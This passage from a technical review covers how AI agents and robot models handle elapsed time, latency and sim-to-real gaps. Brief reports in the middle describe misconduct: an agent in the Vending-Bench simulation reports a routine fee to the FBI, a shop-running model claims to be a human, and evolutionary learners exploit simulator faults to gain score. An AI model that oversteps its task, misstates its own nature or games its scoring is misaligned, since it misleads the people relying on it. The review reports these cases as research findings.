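| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The chat version of GPT-5.1 could evidently make a useful estimate but rarely acted on one unless told to. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it tried. The countdown significantly helped only five of the ten model configurations in the main study, and some of the others almost never reached a deal under any condition. There was no comparison with people, who might also do badly without a clock.

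### When old information goes stale

Time also passes between a user's messages, when the model is not writing anything. If a user asks for a share price again an hour later, the agent should look it up again, but it should not repeat a lookup of the Earth's radius. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in which the last question comes after a short, medium or long gap. People judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

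The study scored 18 models by averaging how often each used the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Always using the tool, never using it and guessing at random would each score 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. The timestamps led most models to use tools more often, whether or not the old answer was still good.

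Models also used tools more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, as if more turns meant older information. The length of a conversation is a poor measure of how long the user was away, but a model that measures time by the amount of text would rely on it. The models seem to have made little use of the timestamps in their reasoning. Fewer than 4 percent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces mentioned one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

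### Missing clock or missing training?

The TicToc results show that giving models the time is not enough. A general reminder that time passes had almost no effect, and detailed rules with examples helped mainly advanced reasoning models such as o3. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned several open models with up to 8 billion parameters on part of the data, and the models' scores rose sharply on scenarios that were not in the training set.

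Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried supplying the time without writing it in the prompt. A program passes the number of elapsed seconds directly into the network, where it changes the internal values h at each layer:

h′ = h + α(γh + β)

γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α is a learned weight that sets how strongly they act. The researchers froze the original weights of a 3-billion-parameter model and trained only these additions and a small adapter. The model then had to choose actions, such as whether to refresh stored data, based on a rule in the prompt and the hidden time.

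The model with the hidden time input chose correctly in 93 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent without the time and 33 percent when the researchers shuffled the times between cases. Its errors with shuffled times mostly matched the wrong time, so it was using the number. A similarly trained model with an ordinary written timestamp reached 99 percent. On a kind of rule that was missing from training, the model with the hidden input was correct only 51 percent of the time. An outside clock measured the time in both versions, so neither model learned to track time by itself.

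These experiments show that models can learn to use the time, but they don't explain why models use it badly without special training. Turn-based training is a plausible cause, but the differences between models in AgentTime do not prove it. Fable and Astra come from different companies and may differ in size, training data and how literally they follow instructions. Even Sol and Astra, which come from the same company and ran in the same harness, had deviations of 1.8 and 1.2.

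Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that reinforcement learning focused on duration instructions could teach the skill, but their experiments do not show where the skill comes from. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with time passing and one without, as Schneider and colleagues did with Frogger and Snake, and then give both copies the AgentTime tasks.

### Days that pass on command

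In business simulations, an agent may have to manage weeks or months of simulated business within a few hours of real time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5, 25 or 75 minutes or by 5 hours, depending on the tool. Another tool skips to the next day.

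The simulated clock is therefore almost independent of the real one. A model can reason for a long time without any simulated time passing, but a single tool call may take up a simulated afternoon. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time, and the model that lasted longest, o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days. If that run took 10 hours, the simulation ran about 530 times as fast as real time. The later Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind.

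Many of the failures began with a mistake about time. An email gave the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. When its attempt to restock failed, the agent did not simply check again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar failure after noticing that the delivery email was newer than its attempt to restock.

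The Vending-Bench agents knew the date but still treated a delivery day as if it were a single moment. Backlund and Petersson tested models from 2024 and early 2025, with five runs each, and current models may no longer make this mistake. Vending-Bench is also a test rather than a training environment, so it cannot show what a model would learn from training on months of days that pass on command.

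A real shop has no command for skipping to the next day. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic recounted in December 2025 that the model lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The simulated customers in Vending-Bench could not have negotiated such a discount, because a formula based on price, season and weather decided what they bought. The tungsten sales are therefore evidence of a gap between simulated and real customers, but little evidence of whether the model could track time. The shop later became profitable with newer models and tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

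## Robots run by large models: what happens during the computation

Large models also control robots. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters in a chat, but it can make a robot's gripper close where an object used to be.

### Vision-language-action models and action chunks

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot actions. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder compresses the images, a language model combines the result with the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations people recorded by steering a robot remotely.

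The models are too slow to compute each action separately. π₀, a 3-billion-parameter model from Physical Intelligence, needs 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card just to process its inputs, but it is meant to supply a new action every 20 milliseconds. It therefore predicts a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*, in one computation. The robot usually carries out only part of a chunk before switching to one based on a newer image. Below, K is the number of actions in a chunk, H is the number the robot carries out, and L is the number of control steps that pass during the computation.

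### Why motionless objects hide the delay

In LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, objects stay where they are until the robot touches them. If a model takes five seconds to compute a chunk of actions, a bowl will not have moved in the meantime. The robot finishes later but still succeeds, so the delay does not affect the success rate.

*LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the objects in 40 LIBERO tasks move, mostly on invisible platforms, and kept the simulation running while each model computed. Six models that succeeded in 94 to 99 percent of attempts with still objects succeeded in only 27 to 58 percent when the objects moved at 3 to 9 centimetres per second. This drop reflects both the computing delay and the motion itself, because a moving object is harder to handle even for a model that computes instantly.

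### Three ways to run the same model

To separate the effects, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, varied speed and latency independently. They also compared three ways of running a model:

- *Stop and compute.* The robot carries out H actions, takes a new image and stands still for L steps until the next chunk is ready.
- *Compute near the end of a chunk.* The computation starts when L of the H actions remain, so the new chunk arrives just as the old one runs out. The first L actions of the new chunk were meant for moments that have already passed, so the robot skips them and carries out the next H.
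- *Compute continuously.* Each computation starts as soon as the previous one ends. The robot switches to every new chunk on arrival, skips its first L actions and carries out the next L.

The age of an observation is the time between taking an image and carrying out an action based on it. When the robot stops to compute, the first action of each chunk is based on an image L steps old and the last on an image L + H − 1 steps old. The average age is

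(H − 1)/2 + L

Computing near the end of a chunk gives the same average, because the robot skips L actions instead of waiting L steps. With continuous computation, the ages run from L to 2L − 1, and the average is

(3L − 1)/2

The table works this out for H = 5, L = 2 and control steps of 50 milliseconds.

| | Stop and compute | Compute near the end | Compute continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of the observation | 200 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms |
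| Movement of an object at 0.1 m/s in that time | 2 cm | 2 cm | 1.25 cm |
| Robot stands still | 2 of every 7 steps | Never | Never |
| A new computation starts every | 350 ms | 250 ms | 100 ms |

If the computation takes only one step, continuous computation lowers the average age to 50 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds for a model that computes instantly but carries out five actions per chunk. The advantage shrinks as the latency L grows and disappears when L reaches H.

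### What a tenth of a second costs

VLALagBench uses four LIBERO tasks. The robot drops a package into a moving basket, sets a bowl down on a moving plate, picks a bowl up from a moving cabinet, or opens a drawer in a moving cabinet. The models were π₀.₅ (a successor to π₀), MolmoAct2 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Each made 200 attempts per condition. The table shows π₀.₅'s success rates on two of the tasks when the robot stopped to compute.

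| Task | Almost still, no latency | 0.1 m/s, no latency | 0.1 m/s, 100 ms latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a bowl down on a moving plate | 93.5% | 71.5% | 40.5% |
| Picking a bowl up from a moving cabinet | 98.5% | 86.5% | 74.0% |

On the plate task, motion alone lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points, and latency lowered it by another 31. On the cabinet task, each lowered it by about 12 points. When the objects barely moved, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed the success rate by only a few points on any task.

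Wen and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to precision and pauses. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and at 0.1 metres per second the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. The basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide, so an old image does less harm in that task, but pauses do more harm because the arm has to keep up with the basket. At 200 milliseconds of latency, the pauses slowed the arm's approach by 34 percent.

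Computing near the end of a chunk removes the pauses but leaves the average age unchanged, so the results show how much the pauses matter. On the basket task, with 200 milliseconds of latency and a speed of 0.1 metres per second, it raised the success rate of π₀.₅ from 48.5 to 81.5 percent and that of MolmoAct2 from 57 to 92 percent, but that of GR00T only from 30 to 32 percent.

The researchers also estimated how much faster an object would have to move to make the task equally hard without latency. The factor is

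λ = 1 + a · (s − s₀)/s₀ + b · I/H

where s is the average age of the observation, s₀ is its value without latency, and I is the number of steps the robot stands still per chunk. The numbers a and b measure sensitivity to old images and to pauses, and the researchers fitted them separately for each model and task. With 100 milliseconds of latency and stops, the average age doubles from 2 steps to 4, and the robot stands still for 2 steps per 5 actions. For π₀.₅, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32 on the plate task, so λ is about 1.46. Latency then has the same effect as a plate moving 46 percent faster. On the cabinet task a is 0.23 and b is 0.07, which gives an increase of only 26 percent.

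The formula predicted π₀.₅'s success rate at latencies left out of the fit with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It worked badly for GR00T, where some fitted values were negative, which would imply that delay helped. GR00T succeeded in only 56 percent of attempts on the plate task when the plate was almost still but started in unfamiliar places, so its failures there had causes other than latency.

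### When computing during movement backfires

Continuous computation worked well at short latencies. With 50 milliseconds of latency and a plate moving at 0.125 metres per second, π₀.₅ succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. The version that computed instantly but used five actions per chunk succeeded in 51.5 percent. At 200 milliseconds, neither way of computing during movement consistently compensated for the latency on the plate and cabinet tasks.

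At 250 milliseconds, both lowered success from 93 to 76 percent, even when the basket was almost still. Stopping to compute lowered it by only two points. The robot that kept moving skipped the first five actions of almost every ten-action chunk and carried out the last five, which the model had to predict further ahead. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes the same shift towards later predictions from earlier images.

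A robot that carries out fewer actions per chunk acts on more recent images, but carrying out too few lowers its success rate. Ren and colleagues tested this with a version of π₀.₅ that took 147 milliseconds per computation. When the robot stopped to compute, latency lowered the success rate by 2.4 percentage points with 16 actions per chunk and by 25.3 points with two, because the robot had to stop more often. When the robot computed while moving, its success rate was zero with one action per chunk, because it usually ran out of actions before the next chunk arrived. The rate peaked at 48.4 percent with six actions and fell to 39.3 percent with 16.

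### Checks in a second simulator and on a real arm

VLALagBench repeated two kinds of task in Isaac Sim with DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects. With 240 milliseconds of latency and pauses, success fell to 50 percent at lower object speeds. The speed went from 0.21 to 0.13 metres per second for dropping a can into a moving box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 metres per second for picking up a moving can. Pauses caused most of the loss in picking up the can, although they had hardly affected π₀.₅'s grasping. How much pauses matter therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

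They also ran MolmoAct2 on a real SO-101 robot arm, with five attempts per condition. It never failed with still objects. With a small bag moving at 0.02 metres per second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced successful grasps from three out of five to none. When the robot had to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second, it succeeded twice when it stopped to compute, four times when it computed near the end of a chunk and five times when it computed continuously. The effects were in the same direction as in the simulations, but five attempts are too few to measure their size.

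### Real-time chunking

When a robot computes its next chunk of actions while still carrying out the current one, the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the old chunk steers the arm over an obstacle and the new one steers it underneath. Either path would work, but switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk. Averaging them gives a smoother movement that may lead straight into the obstacle.

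*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced *real-time chunking* to solve this problem. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot will carry out the next L actions of the old one. The method therefore fixes those actions as the beginning of the new chunk and has the model fill in a consistent continuation, as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

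It works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one and pushes the two closer together. The strength of the push for action i, counting from zero, is

w_i = 1, if i < L

w_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1), if L ≤ i < K − H

w_i = 0, if i ≥ K − H

with c_i = (K − H − i)/(K − H − L + 1). For K = 16, H = 5 and L = 4, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The fifth has 0.71, the eighth 0.19 and the eleventh 0.01, and the last five are free. The gradual decline helps because a few fixed actions are sometimes not enough to stop the model from switching to the other path.

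The method needs no retraining, and other developers have adopted it. The robot model in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), for example, predicts 32 actions at a time and starts a new computation every five steps.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π₀.₅ on two-armed robots in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The comparison with other methods took 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time, and some episodes had an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Throughput did not fall as the delay grew with real-time chunking, but it fell steadily when the robot stopped to wait for the model. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with the extra delay because the arms shook enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

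Real-time chunking was faster even when the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it also reduced mistakes. The trials are good evidence that a robot can move smoothly despite delay. But no object moves by itself in any of the six tasks, so they are weak evidence that a robot can catch something.

### Learning to expect the delay

The extra calculations in real-time chunking add latency. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the model instead learns during training to continue from pending actions. For each example, the training program picks a random delay, gives the model the correct actions for that period as a fixed beginning, and scores only the rest. The pending actions become part of the model's input, as in Ramstedt and Pal's real-time decision process.

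On a real robot, this reduced average latency from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The trained and untrained versions built cardboard boxes and made espresso with about equal success and speed, and both were faster than a robot that stopped to compute. In simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, the trained version did better at delays of two or more steps and very slightly worse at shorter ones. The developer has to choose the range of delays in advance, which for the real robot went up to 200 milliseconds.

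Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, point out that ordinary training scores the model on every action in a chunk, even though with delay the robot never carries out the first few. Their method leaves a random number of early actions out of the score. It also gradually replaces the correct actions in the model's input with the pretrained model's own predictions, which are closer to what it will receive in use. In the same simulated tasks, a delay of four steps reduced success from 89 to 78 percent with this training, and from 83 to 45 percent without it.

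They also tested real-time chunking, without the special training, on a real arm that had to grasp objects precisely. The method performed markedly worse when they added 75 or 150 milliseconds of delay, whereas Black and colleagues had found no loss of performance with 200 milliseconds added. The two studies used different robots, models and control rates, so tolerance of delay on one robot may not carry over to another.

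### How soon the robot reacts

A robot that moves smoothly can still react late. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculated the average time between a sudden event and the robot's response. If the event happens just before the camera takes an image, the response comes after one computation. If it happens just after, the robot first has to go through the rest of the current cycle. For an event at a random moment, the average reaction times are

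with stops: 1.5 · T_c + 0.5 · T_e

without stops: T_c + 0.5 · T_e

where T_c is the computation time and T_e the time spent carrying out the actions from one chunk. For the same T_e, removing the stops therefore saves only half a computation on average. On a modest graphics card, where π₀.₅ needed 303 milliseconds per computation, it reduced the average reaction time from 622 to 470 milliseconds.

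FASTER makes the first action available sooner. Models like π₀.₅ typically refine all the actions in a chunk over about ten steps before sending any to the robot. The next action is easier to predict than distant ones, so FASTER finishes it in one step and sends it while the model refines the others. On the same card, this cut π₀.₅'s average reaction time from 470 to 372 milliseconds. For X-VLA, a model that spends more of its time on refinement, the time fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds.

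The researchers also trained a robot arm to play table tennis. When the arm stopped during computation, it failed to respond to incoming balls. FASTER scored highest on both graphics cards they tested, and its advantage was larger on the slower one.

### What smoothness does not fix

Real-time chunking ties each new chunk to the old plan, which came from an older image. This keeps the movement smooth but can hold the robot to a plan that no longer fits. In LIBERO-Dynamic, real-time chunking produced the smoothest movements but succeeded in only 37.8 percent of attempts. The same model reached 48.4 percent with a simpler method that blended overlapping chunks, and 43.1 percent with stops. Real-time chunking also had higher latency, 170 milliseconds instead of 147, which may explain part of the difference. On a real arm, the simpler method also did better on all three manipulation tasks when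 the robot carried out four actions per chunk.

*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from smoothness when a robot had to pick cubes from a conveyor belt. A method that fitted smooth curves through successive chunks did best, and real-time chunking did as well as FASTER despite having higher latency. These comparisons are based on 15 to 20 attempts per setting.

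They also found a case where newer images did not help. One version of π₀.₅ produced chunks that began with almost no movement. When new chunks arrived too often, the robot kept repeating this slow start and never moved past it.

Newer information about the robot's own body solves only part of the problem. *πR²* (2026) updates the data on the body's position at every control step while slower image processing continues. This helps the robot correct its own movements, but it cannot tell from its joint positions that an object has rolled away. In *FutureRTC* (2026), replacing old body positions with current ones barely helped π₀.₅, and the old camera image was a major source of error.

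*DSDyn-VLA* (2026) adds a small network that corrects the planned actions. In simulation, it kept the success rate above 97 percent at a delay of four steps, while real-time chunking got rapidly worse. But the simulator supplied the exact state of the scene, so the network did not have to process images, which takes time on a real robot.

The demonstrations also limit what a model can do. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) notes that even without pauses, a robot still moves at the speed of its demonstrations, which are usually slow and cautious. In VLALagBench, π₀.₅ moved its hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target moved, as one would expect from a model trained on still objects.

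Ren and colleagues therefore trained models on demonstrations with moving objects. Mixing moving and still objects raised the success rate of π₀.₅ from 57.8 to 69.3 percent. For FastWAM-Joint, a model based on video prediction, training on moving objects alone raised the rate from 40.6 to 49.4 percent. A version that also received earlier images and actions improved more, from 45.4 to 67.1 percent, probably because a single image does not show which way an object is moving. The tests used the same tasks, paths and speeds as the training and changed only where along the path the objects started, so the gains may be smaller for movements the models have never seen.

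## Contact, motors and sensors: how simulated bodies differ from real ones

A small neural network can choose an action in microseconds, but the robot may still fall because its feet, motors and sensors don't behave like the simulated ones. Part of the difference comes from the simulator's physics step.

### A stiff contact in millisecond steps

When a foot lands on a hard floor, the force on it rises from zero to its peak within a few milliseconds. One simple way to simulate this is to let the foot sink slightly into the floor and push it back like a spring. Suppose the foot has a mass m of 1 kilogram and the spring a stiffness k of 100,000 newtons per metre. A mass attached to this spring would oscillate at

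ω = √(k/m) ≈ 316 radians per second

or once every 20 milliseconds. The foot touches the floor for half an oscillation, about 10 milliseconds.

Let x be the foot's position relative to the floor's surface, v its velocity and h the length of the physics step. The simplest method of advancing the simulation, *explicit Euler*, computes both new values from the old ones:

x′ = x + h · v

v′ = v − h · ω² · x

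In reality, the energy ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant as the foot slows down and the spring pushes it back. Putting the new values into that expression gives

E′ = (1 + (hω)²) · E

With a step of 1 millisecond, (hω)² is 0.1, so the energy grows by 10 percent per step. Over the ten steps of a single contact it multiplies by about 2.6, so a ball dropped from 10 centimetres would bounce to about 26 centimetres. With steps a tenth as long, the simulation needs ten times the computation and still adds about 10 percent to the energy per contact.

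*Semi-implicit Euler* updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position:

v′ = v − h · ω² · x

x′ = x + h · v′

The energy now fluctuates around the right value instead of growing, as long as hω is below 2, which for this contact means a step shorter than about 6.3 milliseconds. Bullet, the physics engine that Tan and colleagues used for their trotting robot, integrates motion with a semi-implicit method.

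A stable simulation can still be inaccurate. Suppose the foot arrives at 1 metre per second and the step is 5 milliseconds, safely below the stability limit. The foot travels 5 millimetres per step, and the program detects contact only at the end of a step, so the foot may be up to 5 millimetres deep by then. The two equations give a departure speed between 0.67 and 1.5 metres per second, depending on where the steps fall. A perfect spring would return the foot at exactly 1 metre per second. At 1.5 metres per second, the foot leaves with 125 percent more kinetic energy than it had on arrival.

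### What softer contact does to impact and friction

The longest stable step is 2/ω, or 2√(m/k). Making the spring 100 times softer therefore allows steps ten times as long, so developers who want fast training have good reason to soften contacts. The table shows how softening affects the 1-kilogram foot. The last two rows ignore gravity.

| | Stiff contact (100,000 N/m) | Soft contact (1,000 N/m) |
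|---|---|---|
| Longest stable step | 6.3 ms | 63 ms |
| Depth at which the foot rests | 0.1 mm | 9.8 mm |
| Duration of a bounce | 10 ms | 99 ms |
| Peak force when landing at 1 m/s | 316 N | 32 N |

The physics engines used in practice rarely make contact this soft, and they add damping so that objects do not bounce forever. But their contact is still softer than in the real world. A policy trained on a soft floor can make a robot stamp its feet without a sharp impact, while the same gait on concrete jolts the robot's body and gears.

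Simulated friction is often inaccurate too. On a real floor, friction holds a resting object still until the sideways force exceeds a limit, which is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together. This sudden change from sticking to sliding is as hard to simulate as a stiff contact, so a common approximation makes friction grow smoothly with sliding speed until it reaches the limit. An object at rest then has no friction, so anything on a slope slides. If friction grows by 1,000 newtons for each metre per second, a 1-kilogram block on a 10-degree slope, which needs 1.7 newtons to hold it, creeps downhill at 1.7 millimetres per second. Over a ten-second episode it moves 17 millimetres, enough to spoil a precise grasp. Softening the impact also makes the peak friction too low, because it reduces the peak pressing force.

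Some engines don't model contact as a spring. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a solver that treats contact as hard and respects the friction limit. It computed about 900,000 physics steps per second for a four-legged robot on an ordinary desktop computer, so accurate contact doesn't always make training slow, at least for one robot with rigid parts.

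### Learners that exploit faults in the physics

A learner that searches for high scores will also find simulator errors that raise its score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them, and several involve simulator faults.

One example comes from Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures made of blocks in the 1990s. His simulator used simple Euler integration, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements. But some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which made integration errors build up and drive them through the water at impossible speeds. This fits the formula for the spring, where the energy added per step grows with the square of the frequency.

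In another experiment, creatures sank into the floor between two time steps. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong force, and they used this extra energy to move. This is the same error as in the example with 5-millisecond steps, except that here evolution selected for creatures that triggered it.

Errors can also come from the physical model rather than the integration. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a model of interatomic forces that the physicists had checked carefully. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found a solution that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

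Some strange results come from the test rather than from an error in the simulator. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds, they evolved to be tall and fall over. A real tower would fall the same way, so better physics would not have helped. Sims had to change the test to let each creature settle before scoring began.

People collect anecdotes like these because they are surprising, so they don't show how often learners exploit simulator faults. They probably also leave out many of the subtler exploits. Anyone who watches a video will notice a creature shooting through the water, but a gait that gains a few percent from bouncy contacts looks like good walking until someone runs it on a real robot.

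### Why real torque is late and limited

In the simplest simulation, a joint produces any torque the controller requests, and produces it at once. Tan and colleagues replaced this with a model of an electric motor:

I = (V − K · q̇) / R

τ = K · I

Here V is the voltage supplied to the motor, q̇ its speed, R its electrical resistance, I the current, τ the torque and K a constant of the motor. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so the available torque falls as speed rises.

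By the same equations, a motor's strength changes from hour to hour with its temperature and battery voltage. The resistance of copper wire rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so a motor that is 50 degrees hotter produces about a sixth less torque at standstill from the same voltage. The battery of Tan and colleagues' robot, the Minitaur, could supply from 14.0 to 16.8 volts, and standstill torque is also a sixth lower at 14.0 volts than at 16.8. Motors also change with wear, so they varied the simulated motor's strength by 20 percent in either direction.

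At first, even this model overestimated the motors' torque. The real Minitaur often sank to its feet or could not lift them, although the same controller worked in simulation. A real motor's torque stops rising in proportion to current when the current is high, so Tan and colleagues replaced the second equation with a curve that flattens out.

The Bullet simulator's built-in motor control chose the motor's force so that the joint would satisfy the control rule at the end of each step, whereas a real controller can only react to the current angle. The built-in version therefore stayed stable at settings that made real motors oscillate. It also seemed to damp movement. Policies trained with it learned a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately when running them.

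The simulator also had no latency. To measure the real latency, Tan and colleagues sent a motor a voltage spike lasting one time step and timed how long the resulting movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the small controller next to the motors and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy. They then changed the simulator to store past observations and give the policy one as old as the measured delay.

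To test these changes, the researchers trained 100 trotting policies in each of three ways, then ran the best three from each group three times each on the real robot. Policies from the original simulator did badly on the robot, even when random pushes during training had made them more robust. Policies from the improved simulator, also trained with pushes, scored about the same in simulation and on the robot. When the simulator left out either the motor model or the latency, the resulting policies did not work on the real robot. Each group had only nine runs, but the difference was large.

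### A motor model learned from data

The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them unusually easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, the dog-sized robot that Hwangbo and colleagues used, has a spring between each motor and its joint, along with internal control loops and sensors whose delays are hard to separate. An earlier model of this type of motor had nearly 100 parameters.

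They trained a small neural network to predict the torque instead. Its inputs are the joint's velocity and the difference between the joint's target and actual positions, measured at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The past values provide indirect information about the motor's internal state, which is not among the inputs. To collect training data, they had the robot move its feet up and down at various speeds while people pushed it. The robot has 12 identical motors, and data from each was recorded 400 times a second, so less than four minutes produced over a million samples.

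On recordings from walking, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.97 newton-metres on average. Assuming an ideal motor, which delivers the requested torque instantly, gave an average error of 5.74 newton-metres, about a seventh of the real motor's maximum of 40.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained walking policies with three motor models: the network, the ideal motor, and a set of equations they had adjusted by hand for more than a week. Policies trained with the ideal motor or the equations could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. The robot's legs shook violently, probably because the delays in those models were wrong. The policy trained with the network walked, and another trained with the network ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2 for that robot.

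The policies kept working through more than three months of heavy use, during which the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original. The motor model evidently doesn't have to be exact, although the ideal motor model was too inaccurate to be useful. Training on 30 simulated robots with slightly different masses and dimensions may explain part of this tolerance.

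The network has to learn from data similar to the inputs it will later receive. When the recorded movements covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot developed unnatural oscillations during training. The method also needs a way to measure torque at each joint, and it treats every motor as independent, which would be wrong for hydraulic legs that share one pressure tank.

### Making the real robot follow the simulated one

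The alternative is to leave the simulator alone and change how the real motor responds. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, train policies on an idealised joint:

I · θ̈ = K · (θ_target − θ) − D · θ̇ + f

where θ is the joint's angle, I its inertia, K the strength of the pull towards the target, D the damping and f any outside torque. On the real robot, a controller at each joint makes the motor imitate this equation. It runs 500 times a second and does three things. It works out how the ideal joint would move and, from a simple model of the motor, the torque this should take. It corrects any remaining difference between the ideal and actual angle. And it compares the commanded torque with the measured motion to estimate friction and other disturbances, then cancels them.

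With the published settings for the arm's motors, the ideal joint is fairly slow. It takes about 0.27 seconds to move 95 percent of the way to a new target, and it never overshoots. This matters because no controller can make a motor respond faster than its physical limits allow.

The researchers tested the method on a single joint following a sine wave and on a seven-joint arm tracing a figure eight. The table gives the deviation from the simulated motion, averaged over five runs.

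| Controller | Single joint | Position of the arm's tip |
|---|---|---|
| Factory setting | 2.8° | 37 mm |
| Simple controller, tuned by hand | 1.9° | 4.7 mm |
| New controller without the disturbance estimate | 0.15° | 2.6 mm |
| New controller | 0.10° | 1.3 mm |

The factory setting is a weak comparison because a few hours of tuning would remove most of the arm's error. The new controller still reduced that error by 72 percent compared with the hand-tuned one. A wheeled robot also climbed a slope and a humanoid walked without further training, but Yamamori and colleagues do not report how either robot performed with an ordinary controller. The humanoid's policy had trained with widely varying joint stiffness and friction, so it might have worked even with motors that matched the simulation less closely.

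The method treats the inertia at each joint as constant, which suits motors with high gear ratios, such as those in the arm (99 to 1) and the humanoid (about 500 to 1). At these ratios, the motor's own inertia dominates, so it hardly matters whether the arm is stretched out or folded. Many agile walking robots use low gear ratios, where the inertia at a joint changes with the robot's posture.

*SILO* (Tao, Xu et al., 2026) keeps the simulator running while a real robot arm threads a cable through U-shaped clips. At each step, the program copies the real arm's joint angles into the simulator, and the policy chooses an action from those angles and a camera-based estimate of the cable's position. The simulated arm carries out the action, and the real arm then moves to the position the simulated arm reached. The real motors can respond differently from the simulated ones, provided they reach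 that position before the next step.

With this method, the arm routed a cable through one clip from 15 of 20 starting positions. When the policy controlled the arm directly, with simulated motor settings carefully tuned to match the real ones, it never succeeded. Adding a penalty during training for touching the table or the clip raised this to 10 successes. Matching the motors is therefore only part of the method's benefit. The simulated arm cannot pass through the table, so it never sends the real arm a position inside it, while the tuned policy had to learn to avoid the table from the penalty. With only 20 attempts each, the remaining difference between 15 and 10 could be chance.

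The results with other motor settings are better evidence that the method reduces the need for tuning. Policies trained with weaker or stronger simulated motors each succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, with no adjustments to the real arm. In the full task, the arm routed a rope through three clips in 18 of 24 attempts. It did equally well with an Ethernet cable and a charger cable, although the training simulator modeled every cable as a chain of rigid capsules.

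The drawback is that the arm moves in stops and starts, because the simulator and the real robot have to wait for each other. In effect, Tao and colleagues make the real task turn-based again. This works for a cable that mostly stays put between steps, but it wouldn't for a robot that has to keep its balance.

### Lagging motors and late sensors on small drones

A motor can respond late in two ways. With a *pure delay*, the motor does nothing for a while and then responds fully. With a *lag*, it starts responding at once but builds up gradually. The *time constant* is the time a lagging motor takes to complete 63 percent of the change.

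The motors in a palm-sized drone can have a time constant of about 0.15 seconds. If the policy sends a new command every 0.02 seconds, the thrust has made only 12 percent of the requested change when the next command is due, and it needs 0.45 seconds to make 95 percent. A policy trained with instant motors may respond to the small initial change by commanding more thrust. The thrust then builds up too far, and the drone swings past its target and back again.

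According to Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, gusts and vibration from their own motors easily disturb small drones, and standard simulators often fail to capture these effects. The drones' onboard computers typically run on 0.1 to 0.2 watts, which leaves little power for elaborate corrections.

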